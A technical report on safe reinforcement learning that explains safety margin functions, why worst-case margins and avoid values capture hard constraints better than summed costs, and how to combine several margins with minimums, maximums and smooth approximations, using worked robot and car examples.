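# Combining safety margin functions into one constraint for safe reinforcement learning

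## What a safety constraint must express, and why a sum of costs does not express it

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act so that it collects as much reward as possible. Safe reinforcement learning adds requirements that the agent must not violate. For example, a robot must not fall over, and a car must not hit anything. Such requirements can be written as safety margin functions. A safety margin function g(s) assigns each state s of the system a number that is positive when the state meets the requirement and negative when the state violates it. The size of the number measures the margin by which the state meets or violates the requirement.

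Most tasks have several requirements, so an engineer who works with margins writes one for each requirement and combines them into one function. The engineer then looks ahead from each state to the worst margin still to come, uses the result to train the agent or filter its actions, and checks the outcome. This takes more work than the common practice of assigning a cost to each violation and limiting the total, but the total does not express everything a safety constraint must.

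### States, rewards and values

Suppose a car is driving straight at a wall. The state is everything about the car that affects what happens next, which here is its distance to the wall, d, and its speed, v. The action is how hard the car accelerates or brakes during the next time step, with braking limited to 2 m/s². A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random with fixed probabilities. After each step the agent receives a reward r, a number the designer chose to represent the task, such as the metres covered. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, the set-up is a Markov decision process.

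The agent tries to maximise its discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of the same reward now. The value V(s) of a state is the highest expected return that any policy can collect starting from s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the future into one step and the rest:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ V(s′) ]

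Here s′ is the next state. If the next state is random, the equation averages over the possibilities. An algorithm can start from any guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Because γ is below 1, each pass shrinks the error and the guesses converge. Many algorithms learn a related function, Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards.

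### A limit on average cost

The standard way to add safety is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). The designer defines a cost signal in addition to the reward, and looks for the policy with the highest expected return J(π) among those whose expected total cost J_C(π) does not exceed a limit b.

Suppose a crash costs 1 and everything else costs 0. Without discounting, a policy that crashes on one trip in a hundred has an expected cost of 0.01 and meets a limit of 0.01. Discounting loosens the limit. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 300 adds only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, so a policy that crashes at step 300 of every trip satisfies a limit of 0.05.

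Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, say the main drawback of the CMDP is that a positive limit allows some violations, so it cannot guarantee persistent safety. They add that choosing the limit takes tuning or prior familiarity with the environment. A similar problem can arise during training. Some algorithms guarantee bounds on the violation summed over all training episodes, but *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that episodes under the limit can then cancel out episodes over it, so an agent may alternate between the two and still have a total violation of zero.

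To solve a CMDP, algorithms commonly turn the constraint into a price. The Lagrangian form of the problem is

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of J(π) − λ ( J_C(π) − b )

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price. In the simple scheme that Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe, the multiplier moves in proportion to the violation and never drops below zero. If the limit is 0.01, the current policy has a cost of 0.05 and the step size is 10, then λ rises by 0.4. Once the policy is under the limit, λ falls again.

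Even the right penalty weight may not produce a safe policy. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives a two-action example in which one action keeps the system safe and earns nothing, while the other earns a reward and leads to failure. The discount factor is 0.1 and the limit on discounted risk is 0.01, so the best permitted policy fails with probability 0.1. Only a penalty weight of 10 makes that policy optimal, but at that weight the reward and the penalty cancel exactly, so every failure probability from 0 to 1 gets the same score. An algorithm could therefore solve the penalized problem correctly and return a policy that always fails.

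Some requirements are best expressed as a limit on a total. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) describes total energy consumption as a natural fit for such a limit, but treats accident avoidance as a case for constraints at every step. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a robot holding a glass, which it may release only over a stable surface. A single early release violates this requirement, however many other steps were safe.

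A sum can also express a hard rule exactly. If costs are never negative and the limit is zero, every individual cost has to be zero, as Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. But designers typically use a cost of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, which gives a car ten metres from the wall the same cost as a car ten centimetres from it. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) trained two constrained algorithms on simulated robot navigation with a zero limit, and the resulting agents still often hit the hazards.

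### The worst moment instead of the total

A graded margin carries more information than a 0-or-1 cost, but adding up margins over time would throw the benefit away. Consider two runs of four steps each, with these margins in metres:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 9 | 9 | 9 | −1 | 26 | −1 |
| Run B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 |

Run A has the larger sum but fails, while Run B never comes closer than two metres. The minimum over time ranks the two runs correctly, and its sign alone is enough to tell whether a run was safe.

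The choice between a total and an extreme changes what an agent learns. *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* (2020) illustrates this in a small experiment with the maximum, the mirror image of the minimum. In a grid with scattered rewards, ordinary Q-learning always settled on the bottom row, with a return of 27.5, and never reached the cell with the largest reward (9). A version that maximised the single best reward always took the top row, which contained that cell, and its return of 26.8 was less than three per cent lower.

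The worst margin also satisfies a Bellman equation, because the worst margin from now on is the smaller of the current margin and the worst margin from the next step on. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) makes the general point that an algorithm can compute many such summaries, including the discounted sum and the discounted maximum, one reward at a time.

*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that when outcomes are random, an agent maximising an expected minimum may need to remember its past rewards. Suppose the last step offers a choice between a certain reward of 1 and a coin flip between 0 and 3. If the worst reward so far is 1, the certain option gives an expected minimum of 1 and the coin flip gives 0.5. If the worst so far is 3, the certain option still gives 1, but the coin flip gives 1.5. The best action differs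 even though the state is the same. With deterministic dynamics the agent doesn't need to remember past rewards, because the action that maximises the minimum future reward is also best when past rewards are included in the minimum.

### Safe now, and able to stay safe

If the car is 8 m from the wall and moving towards it at 6 m/s, it will hit the wall whatever it does. Its stopping distance at full braking is v²/(2 × 2) = 36/4 = 9 m. Even if it brakes as hard as it can, it reaches the wall two seconds later, still moving at 2 m/s. It could have stopped only if its speed at that distance had been below about 5.7 m/s. Yet the car has not hit anything so far, and if the margin is simply the distance to the wall, g(s) = 8, which looks comfortable.

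*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) describes the same situation with a pedestrian in place of the wall. It calls such states irrecoverable, meaning that they are not violations themselves but every sequence of actions from them leads to one. The failure set is the set of states where the margin is negative. The safe set, or viability kernel, contains only the states from which some policy can avoid failure forever, so it excludes the irrecoverable states as well as the failure set. For this car, it is the set where d exceeds v²/4. A constraint that checks only the current margin does not detect when the car leaves the safe set, and by the time the margin turns negative, no action can prevent the failure.

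Yang and colleagues ran a version of this example with stronger brakes (10 m/s²) and a controller that re-planned every 0.1 s, checking for collisions a fixed number of steps ahead. With a short look-ahead, some cars crashed from starting states where timely braking would have saved them. With ten steps, the set of starting states the controller handled safely almost matched the true safe set. Ten steps were enough because the cars could stop quickly. A heavier vehicle or a higher speed needs a longer look-ahead, and the designer seldom knows how long. Using the avoid value V_A(s), which is the worst margin over time under the best policy from s, removes the fixed horizon.

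This report counts positive values as safe or achieved, and maximises them. Much of the literature does the reverse. Yang and colleagues write a constraint function h that is at most zero when the state is safe, take its maximum over time, and look for the policy that makes that maximum small. Setting g = −h and swapping maxima with minima converts their convention to the one used here. A car at 8 m and 6 m/s, with brakes of 2 m/s², scores −8 + 9 = +1 in their convention and 8 − 9 = −1 in this one, and both scores mean it is doomed. Flipping the sign is not always enough. Ganai and colleagues use a cost that is zero in every state without a violation, so its negative is never positive and does not show how much room is left.

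### Why a large penalty is hard to get right

A designer could instead keep the ordinary sum of rewards and subtract a large penalty for failure. Massiani and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, any penalty above some finite threshold yields policies that are both safe and optimal. Safe means that they never fail from any state in the safe set, and optimal means that they earn as much reward as the best policy that never fails.

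A policy that stays in the safe set never receives the penalty, so raising the penalty does not change its return. Outside the safe set, failure is certain, so raising the penalty lowers the value of every state there without limit. When the penalty is large enough, every state outside the set has a lower value than every state inside it, and no optimal policy leaves the set. The main conditions for the proof are deterministic dynamics, bounded rewards and an upper bound on the time to failure from any state outside the safe set.

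This result applies when the permitted risk is zero, which leaves no trade-off. It is therefore consistent with a simple problem from Ramirez and colleagues in which no fixed penalty recovers the constrained solution. The problem is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a level strictly between 0 and 1. The constrained solution is the point where the constraint binds, part-way along a trade-off between lowering cos x and keeping sin x small. Every penalty coefficient instead sends the solution to one end of the interval.

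How large the penalty must be depends on how long failure can take. Thomas and colleagues derive a sufficient size for an agent that, once it has failed, receives −C at every later step:

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

where r_max and r_min bound the ordinary reward and H is the largest number of steps between entering a doomed state and failing. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, steps last 0.1 s and γ be 0.9. If the car's top speed is 6 m/s, a doomed car can brake for at most 3 s before impact, so H = 30 and C must exceed about 22.6. Raise the top speed to 20 m/s and H becomes 100. C must then exceed roughly 37,600. With γ = 0.99 the second figure falls to about 1.7, but the discount factor also shapes how the agent does its task, and the designer may not be free to change it.

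The penalty needed also depends on the task reward. In a simplified satellite model with γ = 0.6, Massiani and colleagues compared several rewards for holding an orbit. When the agent received 1 at the target orbit and 0 elsewhere, any positive penalty was enough. A reward for being near the right altitude, whatever the speed, required a penalty of 111, because the agent also received it in states where failure was already unavoidable. A reward that discouraged high speed and thruster use required a penalty of 136.

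Computing the threshold in advance requires knowing the longest doomed run and values inside the safe set, which is close to knowing the answer already. For environments with randomness, Nangue Tasse and colleagues derive a minimum penalty from two other quantities, the longest expected time to reach an end state and how much actions influence where the agent ends up. Calculating either exactly requires considering all policies, so in practice their algorithm uses an estimate based on the values the agent has learned so far. Trial and error also takes a lot of computation. In an example that Ramirez and colleagues reproduce, finding a coefficient that made a neural network half sparse took seven full training runs.

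A very large penalty would work in theory, but in practice it can make the numerical problem ill-conditioned and discourage exploration, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that it slows learning. The theorem also doesn't cover some popular algorithms, such as soft actor-critic, which gives the agent extra reward for keeping its actions random. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) showed that with this extra reward, no finite penalty recovers the constrained problem exactly, because the optimal policy always gives unsafe actions some probability. A large enough penalty does make the most likely action in each state safe. *Safe Value Functions* left open whether any finite penalty suffices once a neural network approximates the values.

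One case in that paper has almost none of these problems. If the task reward is zero everywhere, any positive penalty works, and the safe set is the set of states where the value function is not negative. Most of the difficulty comes from putting the task and the failures into the same sum. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the branch of optimal control that the avoid value comes from, computes safety separately from the task, using the worst margin over time, and needs no penalty.

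## Writing a margin function for each requirement

The avoid value takes a margin function as its input. For obstacles, the usual choice is the signed distance from the robot to the obstacle's edge, which is positive outside the obstacle and negative inside it.

### Distances and limits

Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, represent obstacles as disks. If a disk has centre o and radius ρ, a robot at position p has the margin

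g(s) = ‖p − o‖ − ρ

where the double bars stand for straight-line length. With a disk of radius 2 m at the origin, a robot at (3, 4) has a margin of 5 − 2 = 3 m, and a robot at (1, 0) has a margin of −1 m. To keep a robot inside a disk, the engineer flips the sign. The disk can also move, as long as its position is part of the state. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a pursuit game in which one car loses if another comes within 0.25 of it, so one of its margins is the distance between the cars minus 0.25.

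Boxes need a slightly longer formula. The one below is the two-dimensional form of an entry in a catalogue of distance functions that Quilez compiled for computer graphics. For a box with centre c, width w and height h:

q = ( |x − c_x| − w/2, |y − c_y| − h/2 )

g(s) = ‖max(q, 0)‖ + min( max(q_x, q_y), 0 )

The function max(q, 0) replaces any negative entry of q with zero. Outside the box, the first term is the distance to the nearest side or corner and the second is zero. Inside, the first term is zero and the second is the depth as a negative number. For a box 4 m wide and 2 m high centered at the origin, the point (5, 5) has q = (3, 4) and a margin of 5 m. The point (1, 0.5) has q = (−1, −0.5) and a margin of −0.5 m.

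For a polygon, a program computes the distance from the robot to the closest point on any edge, then sets the sign by checking whether the robot is inside. Suppose the robot must stay inside a triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 3). At (2, 1), the distances to the three sides are 2, 1 and 0.4, so the margin is 0.4.

Margin functions are easier to write for limits on a single quantity. A speed limit gives g(s) = v_max − |v|, so a car travelling at 4.5 m/s under a limit of 6 m/s has a margin of 1.5 m/s. A gripper pressing with 14 N under a limit of 20 N has a margin of 6 N. For stability, an engineer can limit the tilt angle in the same way, or use the polygon formula. A robot standing still stays upright while the point directly below its centre of mass lies inside the polygon that its feet span. If that polygon is the triangle above, with coordinates in decimetres, a robot with its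 centre of mass over (2, 1) has a stability margin of 4 cm.

### What the theory requires

A task with a goal also needs a target margin function, l(s), which is positive inside the goal region and negative outside it. Hsu and colleagues require both l and g to have the correct sign everywhere and to be Lipschitz continuous. A function is Lipschitz continuous if there is a constant L such that

|g(s) − g(s̃)| ≤ L ‖s − s̃‖ for every pair of states s and s̃

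The smallest such L, the Lipschitz constant, is the function's steepest slope. For a signed distance it is 1 with respect to position, because moving the robot 10 cm changes its clearance by at most 10 cm. A function that jumps from +1 to −1 at the obstacle's edge has no such constant, because two states on either side of the edge can be arbitrarily close together. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) note in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* that when learning uses a discount factor, the margin must also be bounded for the discounted equation to have exactly one solution. An engineer can bound the margin by clipping it.

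The allowed region and the goal region can have almost any shape, including shapes with dents, holes, or separate pieces. Hsu and colleagues assume only that both regions are closed, meaning that they include their own edges.

The margin also doesn't have to be an exact distance. For the box, max(q_x, q_y) alone has the same sign as the full formula everywhere, although at (5, 5) it gives 4 m instead of 5 m. Quilez labels such functions "bound" because they give only a lower bound on the true distance, and the catalogue has only a bound for an ellipsoid. Both margins lead to the same safe set, because the safe set depends only on the dynamics and the failure set, and the failure set depends only on the margin's sign.

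### Two published examples

The running example in Hsu and colleagues' paper is a particle on a plane. It moves upwards at a constant speed and can only drift left, drift right or go straight. It has to reach a target box without touching three obstacle boxes or leaving a rectangular domain. All the margins use the simple box formula, with signs converted here so that positive means safe or achieved.

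The sizes in this table are illustrative. The domain is 4 wide and 10 high, centred at (0, 5). The obstacle is 1 wide and 2 high, centred at (1, 4), and the target is a unit square centred at (0, 9). The particle is at (−1, 4.5), and Δx and Δy are its horizontal and vertical distances from the centre of each box.

| Requirement | Margin | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the domain | min( w/2 − Δx, h/2 − Δy ) | min(1, 4.5) = 1 |
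| Avoid the obstacle | max( Δx − w/2, Δy − h/2 ) | max(1.5, −0.5) = 1.5 |
| Be in the target | min( w/2 − Δx, h/2 − Δy ) | min(−0.5, −4) = −4 |

The margin for staying inside a box is a minimum because both coordinates must be within range, while the margin for avoiding a box is a maximum because one coordinate out of range is enough. These are easy to swap, and the obstacle formula printed in the paper does so. After conversion, it takes the minimum, which gives −0.5 here and would count the particle as crashed merely for being level with the obstacle. Evaluating each margin at a few states where the answer is obvious catches such mistakes.

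The second example is Lunar Lander, a standard simulated task in which a craft with three engines must land. Its six state variables are two position coordinates, the tilt, and the rates of change of all three. The ground and the left, right and top edges of the screen form a polygon, and the safety margin is the signed distance from the lander's centre to the edge of that polygon, positive inside. If the lander is inside and the nearest part of the edge is ground 0.5 away, the margin is 0.5. The target margin is the signed distance to a rectangle inside the polygon. The printed safety margin already has a positive sign inside the polygon, contrary to the paper's own convention, so only the target margin needs its sign flipped.

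Neither safety margin includes velocity, so the look-ahead has to account for it, as with the car and the wall.

### Graded and binary signals

A margin function that returns only +1 for safe and −1 for violated still gives the worst value over time the correct sign, but the learner can't use it to compare two safe options. The car from the previous section is 8 m from the wall and can brake at 2 m/s². At 5 m/s it can stop 1.75 m from the wall, and at 5.6 m/s it can stop 0.16 m away. These distances are the avoid values when the margin is the distance to the wall. With the binary signal, both values are +1, and the value drops to −1 as soon as the car is going too fast to stop in time.

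Hsu and colleagues compared their margins with a sparse signal on the particle task. The sparse signal was a reward for entering the target, a penalty for a violation and zero everywhere else, summed over time. With a penalty of 1, the sparse agent learned a reasonable set of successful starting positions, but its paths often ran close to the obstacles. The agent trained on margins stayed farther from the obstacles and succeeded more often. In a second layout with two thin obstacles, the sparse agent failed to steer round them from the region below, even when training episodes ended at each collision. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the value changes so abruptly at the obstacles that the reward for the target hardly spreads to that region. The two agents also differed in their discount factors and in whether they used a sum or an extreme over time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect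 of a graded signal.

Nakamura and colleagues compared margin functions in a simulation where a car moves at constant speed, can only steer, and must avoid two circular obstacles. They changed only the margin, and computed the value function on a grid to rule out learning error. With a nearly binary margin from a classifier, all the actions they sampled near an obstacle had similarly high safety values. With a smooth margin, about half of the same actions scored as less safe.

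They also proved a bound on how steep the value can be. If L_g is the Lipschitz constant of the margin and L_f limits how far one time step can spread two nearby states apart, the Lipschitz constant of the discounted value is at most

L_g × max( 1, (1 − γ) / (1 − γL_f) )

as long as γL_f is below 1. With γ = 0.9 and L_f = 1.05, the value can be at most about 1.8 times as steep as the margin. With γ = 0.99 and the same dynamics, γL_f is about 1.04 and the theorem doesn't apply. Because this is an upper limit, it shows that a gentle margin keeps the value gentle under these conditions, and the claim that a steep margin does harm rests on the experiments.

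Binary labels are practical because, as Nakamura and colleagues point out, a person can easily mark a camera image as a failure but can't easily put a number on how close the robot is to failing. Margins learned from such labels tend to start out nearly binary.

### Saturated and flat margins

A margin saturates when it stops changing with distance, and whether this matters depends on where it happens. Jang and Xiao cap the signed distance at a positive constant δ and prove that the capped value is the smaller of the original value and δ. The cap never changes the value's sign, so the safe set stays the same. It also saves computation. If a robot moves at up to 2 m/s, the look-ahead is 3 s and δ is 0.5 m, an obstacle more than 6.5 m away can't affect the result, so the program can ignore it.

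Saturation close to the boundary is more harmful. The function tanh(10d), where d is the distance to an obstacle in metres, has the correct sign and is bounded, but it reaches 0.995 at 30 cm. Beyond that, a learner can barely tell distances apart. Nakamura and colleagues reduced this effect by penalising steep slopes while training the margin on the same binary labels. In the car simulation, the largest change in the margin over one time step fell from 1.2 to 0.17, and the margin separated safe from failed states about as accurately as before. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) replaces a classifier with an unbounded signed function, so that a planner has a usable slope to follow everywhere.

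The opposite fault is a margin that is too flat near zero. For example, g = d³ also has the correct sign, but 10 cm from the obstacle it is only 0.001. A neural network that approximates it with an error of 0.01 can get the sign wrong as far as 21 cm from the edge. With g = d, the same error can change the sign only within 1 cm of the edge. Flatness also matters in theory. Hsu and colleagues prove that the set of states their discounted method identifies as successful approaches the true set as γ approaches 1, but the proof assumes that the value is not constant around any point where it equals zero. An exact signed distance always has a slope of 1, so the margin itself has neither fault.

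### Proxies and quantities the agent cannot observe

A margin can be mathematically sound and still measure the wrong thing. The lander's margin is measured from the centre of the craft and doesn't depend on its orientation. If the hull extends 0.3 from the centre, it can touch the ground while the margin is still 0.3. Similarly, the stability margin based on the feet is valid for a robot standing still, but a robot moving fast enough can tip over while its centre of mass is above its feet. Hsu and colleagues describe their objective as an exact encoding of the task, unlike a sum of costs. This is true of how the objective combines g and l over time, but it can't correct a g that ignores the hull's size and orientation.

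Other margins depend on something the agent cannot sense. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax had to stay at or below 72°C, so the margin is 72 − T, where T is the wax's temperature in °C. They trained two safety filters, programs that override the robot's planned action when it would lead to a violation. In 20 trials, the filter that received both infrared and colour images always lifted the pan in time, while the filter that received only colour images failed 85% of the time.

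A routine accuracy check could have missed how poorly the colour images reveal overheating. A simple classifier using these images identified overheating with 87% accuracy, but with only 63% when safe and overheated images were weighted equally. The colour images carried an estimated 22% of the information needed to tell safe from overheated images, compared with 80% for infrared. The overheating label was itself a proxy, based on the wax's average brightness in the infrared image, which can stay below the limit while one spot exceeds it.

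Sometimes the agent can detect a violation only after it has happened. In the same study, a robot tilted an opaque bottle that might or might not contain rice. A camera shows spilt rice clearly, but not whether a closed bottle is full. With the camera alone, the robot's predictive model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that then caused one. With a touch sensor on the gripper, this happened once.

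Even the right sensor is not always enough, because many robots compress each image into a short code before using it. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) examines obstacles that appear only in the camera image. Almost every safe action shared a region of the code with some hazard when the code was built for planning, but fewer than half did when it was trained only on safety labels. At the same rate of missed hazards, a safety filter using the second code rejected about half as many safe actions.

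### Adding a buffer

Engineers often subtract a constant b from the margin to allow for measurement error or the size of the robot. Geometrically, this enlarges every obstacle by b. Interactive Computer Graphics' *Signed Distance Function* includes such a tolerance in its box formula. Yang and colleagues allow the designer's constraint to differ from the real one, provided that any state satisfying the designer's version also satisfies the real one. This condition holds when b is subtracted from the margin but not when it is added.

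Larger buffers reduce the space a robot can use. If a robot of radius 0.3 m has to pass through a doorway 1 m wide, a buffer of 0.3 m on each side leaves its centre a band 0.4 m wide. Adding 0.15 m to each buffer for sensor error reduces the band to 0.1 m, and adding 0.25 m instead would leave no room to pass.

A buffer is also a poor substitute for looking ahead. Without a look-ahead, the car with weak brakes would need a 9 m buffer to be safe at 6 m/s. The same buffer would keep it 9 m from the wall at 1 m/s, when it can stop in 25 cm. Combined with the avoid value, a 1 m buffer reduces the highest safe speed 8 m from the wall only slightly, from about 5.7 to 5.3 m/s.

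The buffer b is easiest to choose when the margin is an exact distance, because b is then a length. With g = d³ and d in metres, subtracting 0.001 moves the boundary by 10 cm, but subtracting 0.002 moves it by less than 13 cm. With the simple box formula, a buffer of 20 cm moves each side by 20 cm but puts the new corners 28 cm from the old ones.

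## Combining several margins into one function

A robot that must keep clear of a wall, obey a speed limit and stay upright has three margin functions, but the avoid value is defined for only one. The engineer must therefore combine them into a single function that is positive when all three requirements are met and negative when any is violated.

### AND, OR and NOT

| Specification | Combined margin | With g₁ = 5 and g₂ = −1 |
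|---|---|---|
| Both requirements hold | min(g₁, g₂) | −1 |
| At least one holds | max(g₁, g₂) | 5 |
| The first does not hold | −g₁ | −5 |

These rules nest as in ordinary logic. For example, −min(g₁, g₂) equals max(−g₁, −g₂), because a state breaks "slow and upright" exactly when it breaks "slow" or "upright". *Learning Performance-oriented Control Barrier Functions Under Complex Safety Constraints and Limited Actuation* (Manda, Chen and Fazlyab, 2024) describes a pair of rectangular obstacles this way. The margin for being inside one box is a minimum, as before, so the margin for being inside either is the maximum of two minimums, and changing its sign gives the safety margin.

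Adding the margins does not work. In the table's example, the state violates the second requirement, but the sum is +4. Giving the second margin a weight of 6 makes this sum negative, but raising the first margin from 5 to 7 makes it positive again. Multiplying the margins does not work either, because two violations of −1 and −2 have a product of +2. *Control Barrier Corridors* (Arslan and Atanasov, 2026) points out another problem with products, which is that when both margins are close to zero, so is the slope of their product.

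The look-ahead can use the exact minimum. Hsu and colleagues require Lipschitz continuity, and if every margin has Lipschitz constant L, the minimum and maximum of the margins do too.

### A smooth minimum

The minimum has a kink wherever two margins cross, because its slope switches from that of one margin to that of the other. This causes trouble for methods that use the slope to choose an action, such as control barrier functions, which limit how fast a margin may shrink. A small movement of the robot can then make its command jump. The usual remedy is the soft minimum:

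softmin(g₁, …, g_N) = −(1/κ) ln( e^(−κg₁) + … + e^(−κg_N) )

The sharpness κ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. To see how far this is from the true minimum m, take m out of the logarithm:

softmin = m − (1/κ) ln( e^(−κ(g₁−m)) + … + e^(−κ(g_N−m)) )

No margin is below m, so every exponential is at most 1, and the one for the smallest margin is exactly 1. The sum therefore lies between 1 and N, and its logarithm between 0 and ln N. This gives the bound

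m − (ln N)/κ ≤ softmin ≤ m

The soft minimum is never above the true minimum, so whenever it is positive, every requirement holds. However, it can be negative in a safe state, which is then rejected. For two margins of 0.1, it is 0.1 − 0.693/10 = 0.031 at κ = 10, but 0.1 − 0.693/2 = −0.247 at κ = 2. The error is largest when all the margins are equal, as here, and is almost zero when one is far below the rest.

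To keep the error under 5 cm with ten distance margins, κ must be at least ln 10 / 0.05, or about 46 per metre. The price of a large κ is a sharper bend where margins cross. The slope of the soft minimum is a weighted average of the individual slopes, with weights

w_i = e^(−κ(g_i − softmin))

that add up to 1. With margins of 0.1 and 0.5, the smaller one has 98% of the weight at κ = 10 and 69% at κ = 2. At the lower setting, an obstacle with plenty of clearance still has a noticeable effect on the steering.

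### The soft maximum needs a buffer

The soft maximum for OR is (1/κ) ln( e^(κg₁) + … + e^(κg_N) ). By the same argument, it lies between the true maximum and the true maximum plus (ln N)/κ. This overestimate is dangerous because it can cause a violation to be classified as safe. For example, if two alternatives both fail with margins of −0.1, the soft maximum is −0.031 at κ = 10 but +0.247 at κ = 2. Molnar and Ames (2023) correct this in *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications* by subtracting b/κ. With b = ln N, the result never exceeds the true maximum.

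Their first example is a rectangular robot that has to get past a rectangular obstacle. They enlarge the obstacle by the robot's size, so that they only have to track the robot's centre, which must be left of OR right of OR above OR below the enlarged rectangle. Each of the four conditions is a half-plane with a simple linear margin. For the box 4 m wide and 2 m high centred at the origin, the margins are −x − 2, x − 2, y − 1 and −y − 1. With κ = 2, as in their example, the choice of buffer has these effects:

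| Buffer b | Value at the corner (2, 1) | Where the safe region starts, measured outward from the middle of the right side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.351 | −0.16 m (inside the box) |
| ln 2 | 0.005 | 0.27 m |
| ln 4 | −0.342 | 0.66 m |

Molnar and Ames set b to ln 2 instead of the general value ln 4, because only two half-planes meet at any corner and the other two contribute almost nothing there. In this box, that small contribution raises the value at the corner to 0.005, when it should be zero or less, so the function accepts a sliver about 5 mm deep at each corner. Raising b from 0.693 to 0.703 removes the sliver.

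In their simulation, a safety filter using this function took the robot smoothly round the corner to its goal. When they used the exact maximum, the velocity command jumped at the corner, which they note real motors may have difficulty following.

A fixed buffer also removes usable space where the buffer isn't needed. If one alternative has a margin of 1 and the other −1, the uncorrected soft maximum at κ = 2 is 1.009, close to the true maximum of 1, but subtracting ln 2 / 2 lowers it to 0.66. Wei, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Barrier-State-Based Safe Navigation in Complex Environments Using Look-Ahead Safety Corridors*, met this problem when they joined overlapping safe regions along a robot's planned path, where the lost space could close a narrow passage. They replaced the constant with a correction based on the entropy of the weights, which is ln N when all the weights are equal and near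 zero when one dominates. Subtracting the full entropy divided by κ leaves the weighted average of the margins, which can't exceed the largest margin and is 0.96 in the example.

Other smooth functions can err in the unsafe direction even for AND. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) merges the safety costs from all the steps of a flight by averaging the exponentials instead of adding them, so that the result depends less on the number of steps. For margins, averaging over N steps raises the soft minimum by (ln N)/κ. If a flight has a margin of 1 at 99 steps and −0.1 at one step, then with κ = 10 the ordinary soft minimum is −0.10 but the averaged version is +0.36, so the violation is missed. Averaging therefore requires a much larger κ or a stricter limit than zero. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear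 Systems* (2025) lists several more substitutes, including Boltzmann functions and mellowmax, and each needs to be checked for which way it errs.

### Nested specifications

Real specifications mix AND and OR. With three rectangular obstacles, the robot must be past some edge of the first AND past some edge of the second AND past some edge of the third. Molnar and Ames compute such combinations without returning to logarithms at every level:

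1. Replace each margin g by H = e^(κg).
2. At an OR, add the H values of the group.
3. At an AND, add the reciprocals of the H values and take the reciprocal of the result.
4. At the top, return (ln H − b)/κ.

Suppose a robot must be left of a box (margin −1) or above it (margin 0.5), and must also keep to a scaled speed limit (margin 0.3). With κ = 10, the OR gives e⁻¹⁰ + e⁵ ≈ 148.4. The AND combines this with e³ ≈ 20.1 to give 17.7, so with no buffer the combined margin is (ln 17.7)/10 ≈ 0.287. The exact value is min(max(−1, 0.5), 0.3) = 0.3.

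The errors add up over the levels. Let B_OR be the sum, over all the OR levels, of the logarithm of the largest group size at that level, and let B_AND be the same for the AND levels. Molnar and Ames prove that

−(B_AND + b)/κ ≤ smooth value − exact value ≤ (B_OR − b)/κ

A buffer of b = B_OR therefore guarantees that the smooth function never accepts an unsafe state. In the three-obstacle example, each OR group has four members and the AND group has three. The simulation used κ = 10 and b = ln 2, so the smooth value could be up to 0.18 too low or 0.07 too high. The general theorem doesn't cover this buffer, which relies on the argument about corners. In another example, a vehicle must stay between the two edges of at least one of four roads, with κ = 10 and no buffer. The smooth value can then be up to 0.14 too high, so the accepted region may extend slightly past the road edge, most plausibly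 where roads meet.

Manda and colleagues apply the correction at each level instead. Soft minimums and maximums rise when any of their inputs rises, so feeding lower bounds into a lower bound gives another lower bound. They then train a neural network to shrink the composed region to the part where the system can stay safe. They subtract the network's output, which is never negative, from the composed function, so no error in the network can make the safe region include an obstacle.

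### At least r out of p

Some specifications count. "At least two of these three requirements" is

max( min(g₁, g₂), min(g₂, g₃), min(g₁, g₃) )

which Manda and colleagues give as an example. The number of groups grows quickly with the number of requirements. Ong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial Control Barrier Functions*, use a shorter route, which is to sort the margins and take the r-th largest. If it is positive, at least r margins are. For margins of 4, −1 and 2, the second largest is 2, and the longer formula gives the same answer. Taking the largest is OR and taking the smallest is AND, so both are special cases, and sorted combinations can nest like any others.

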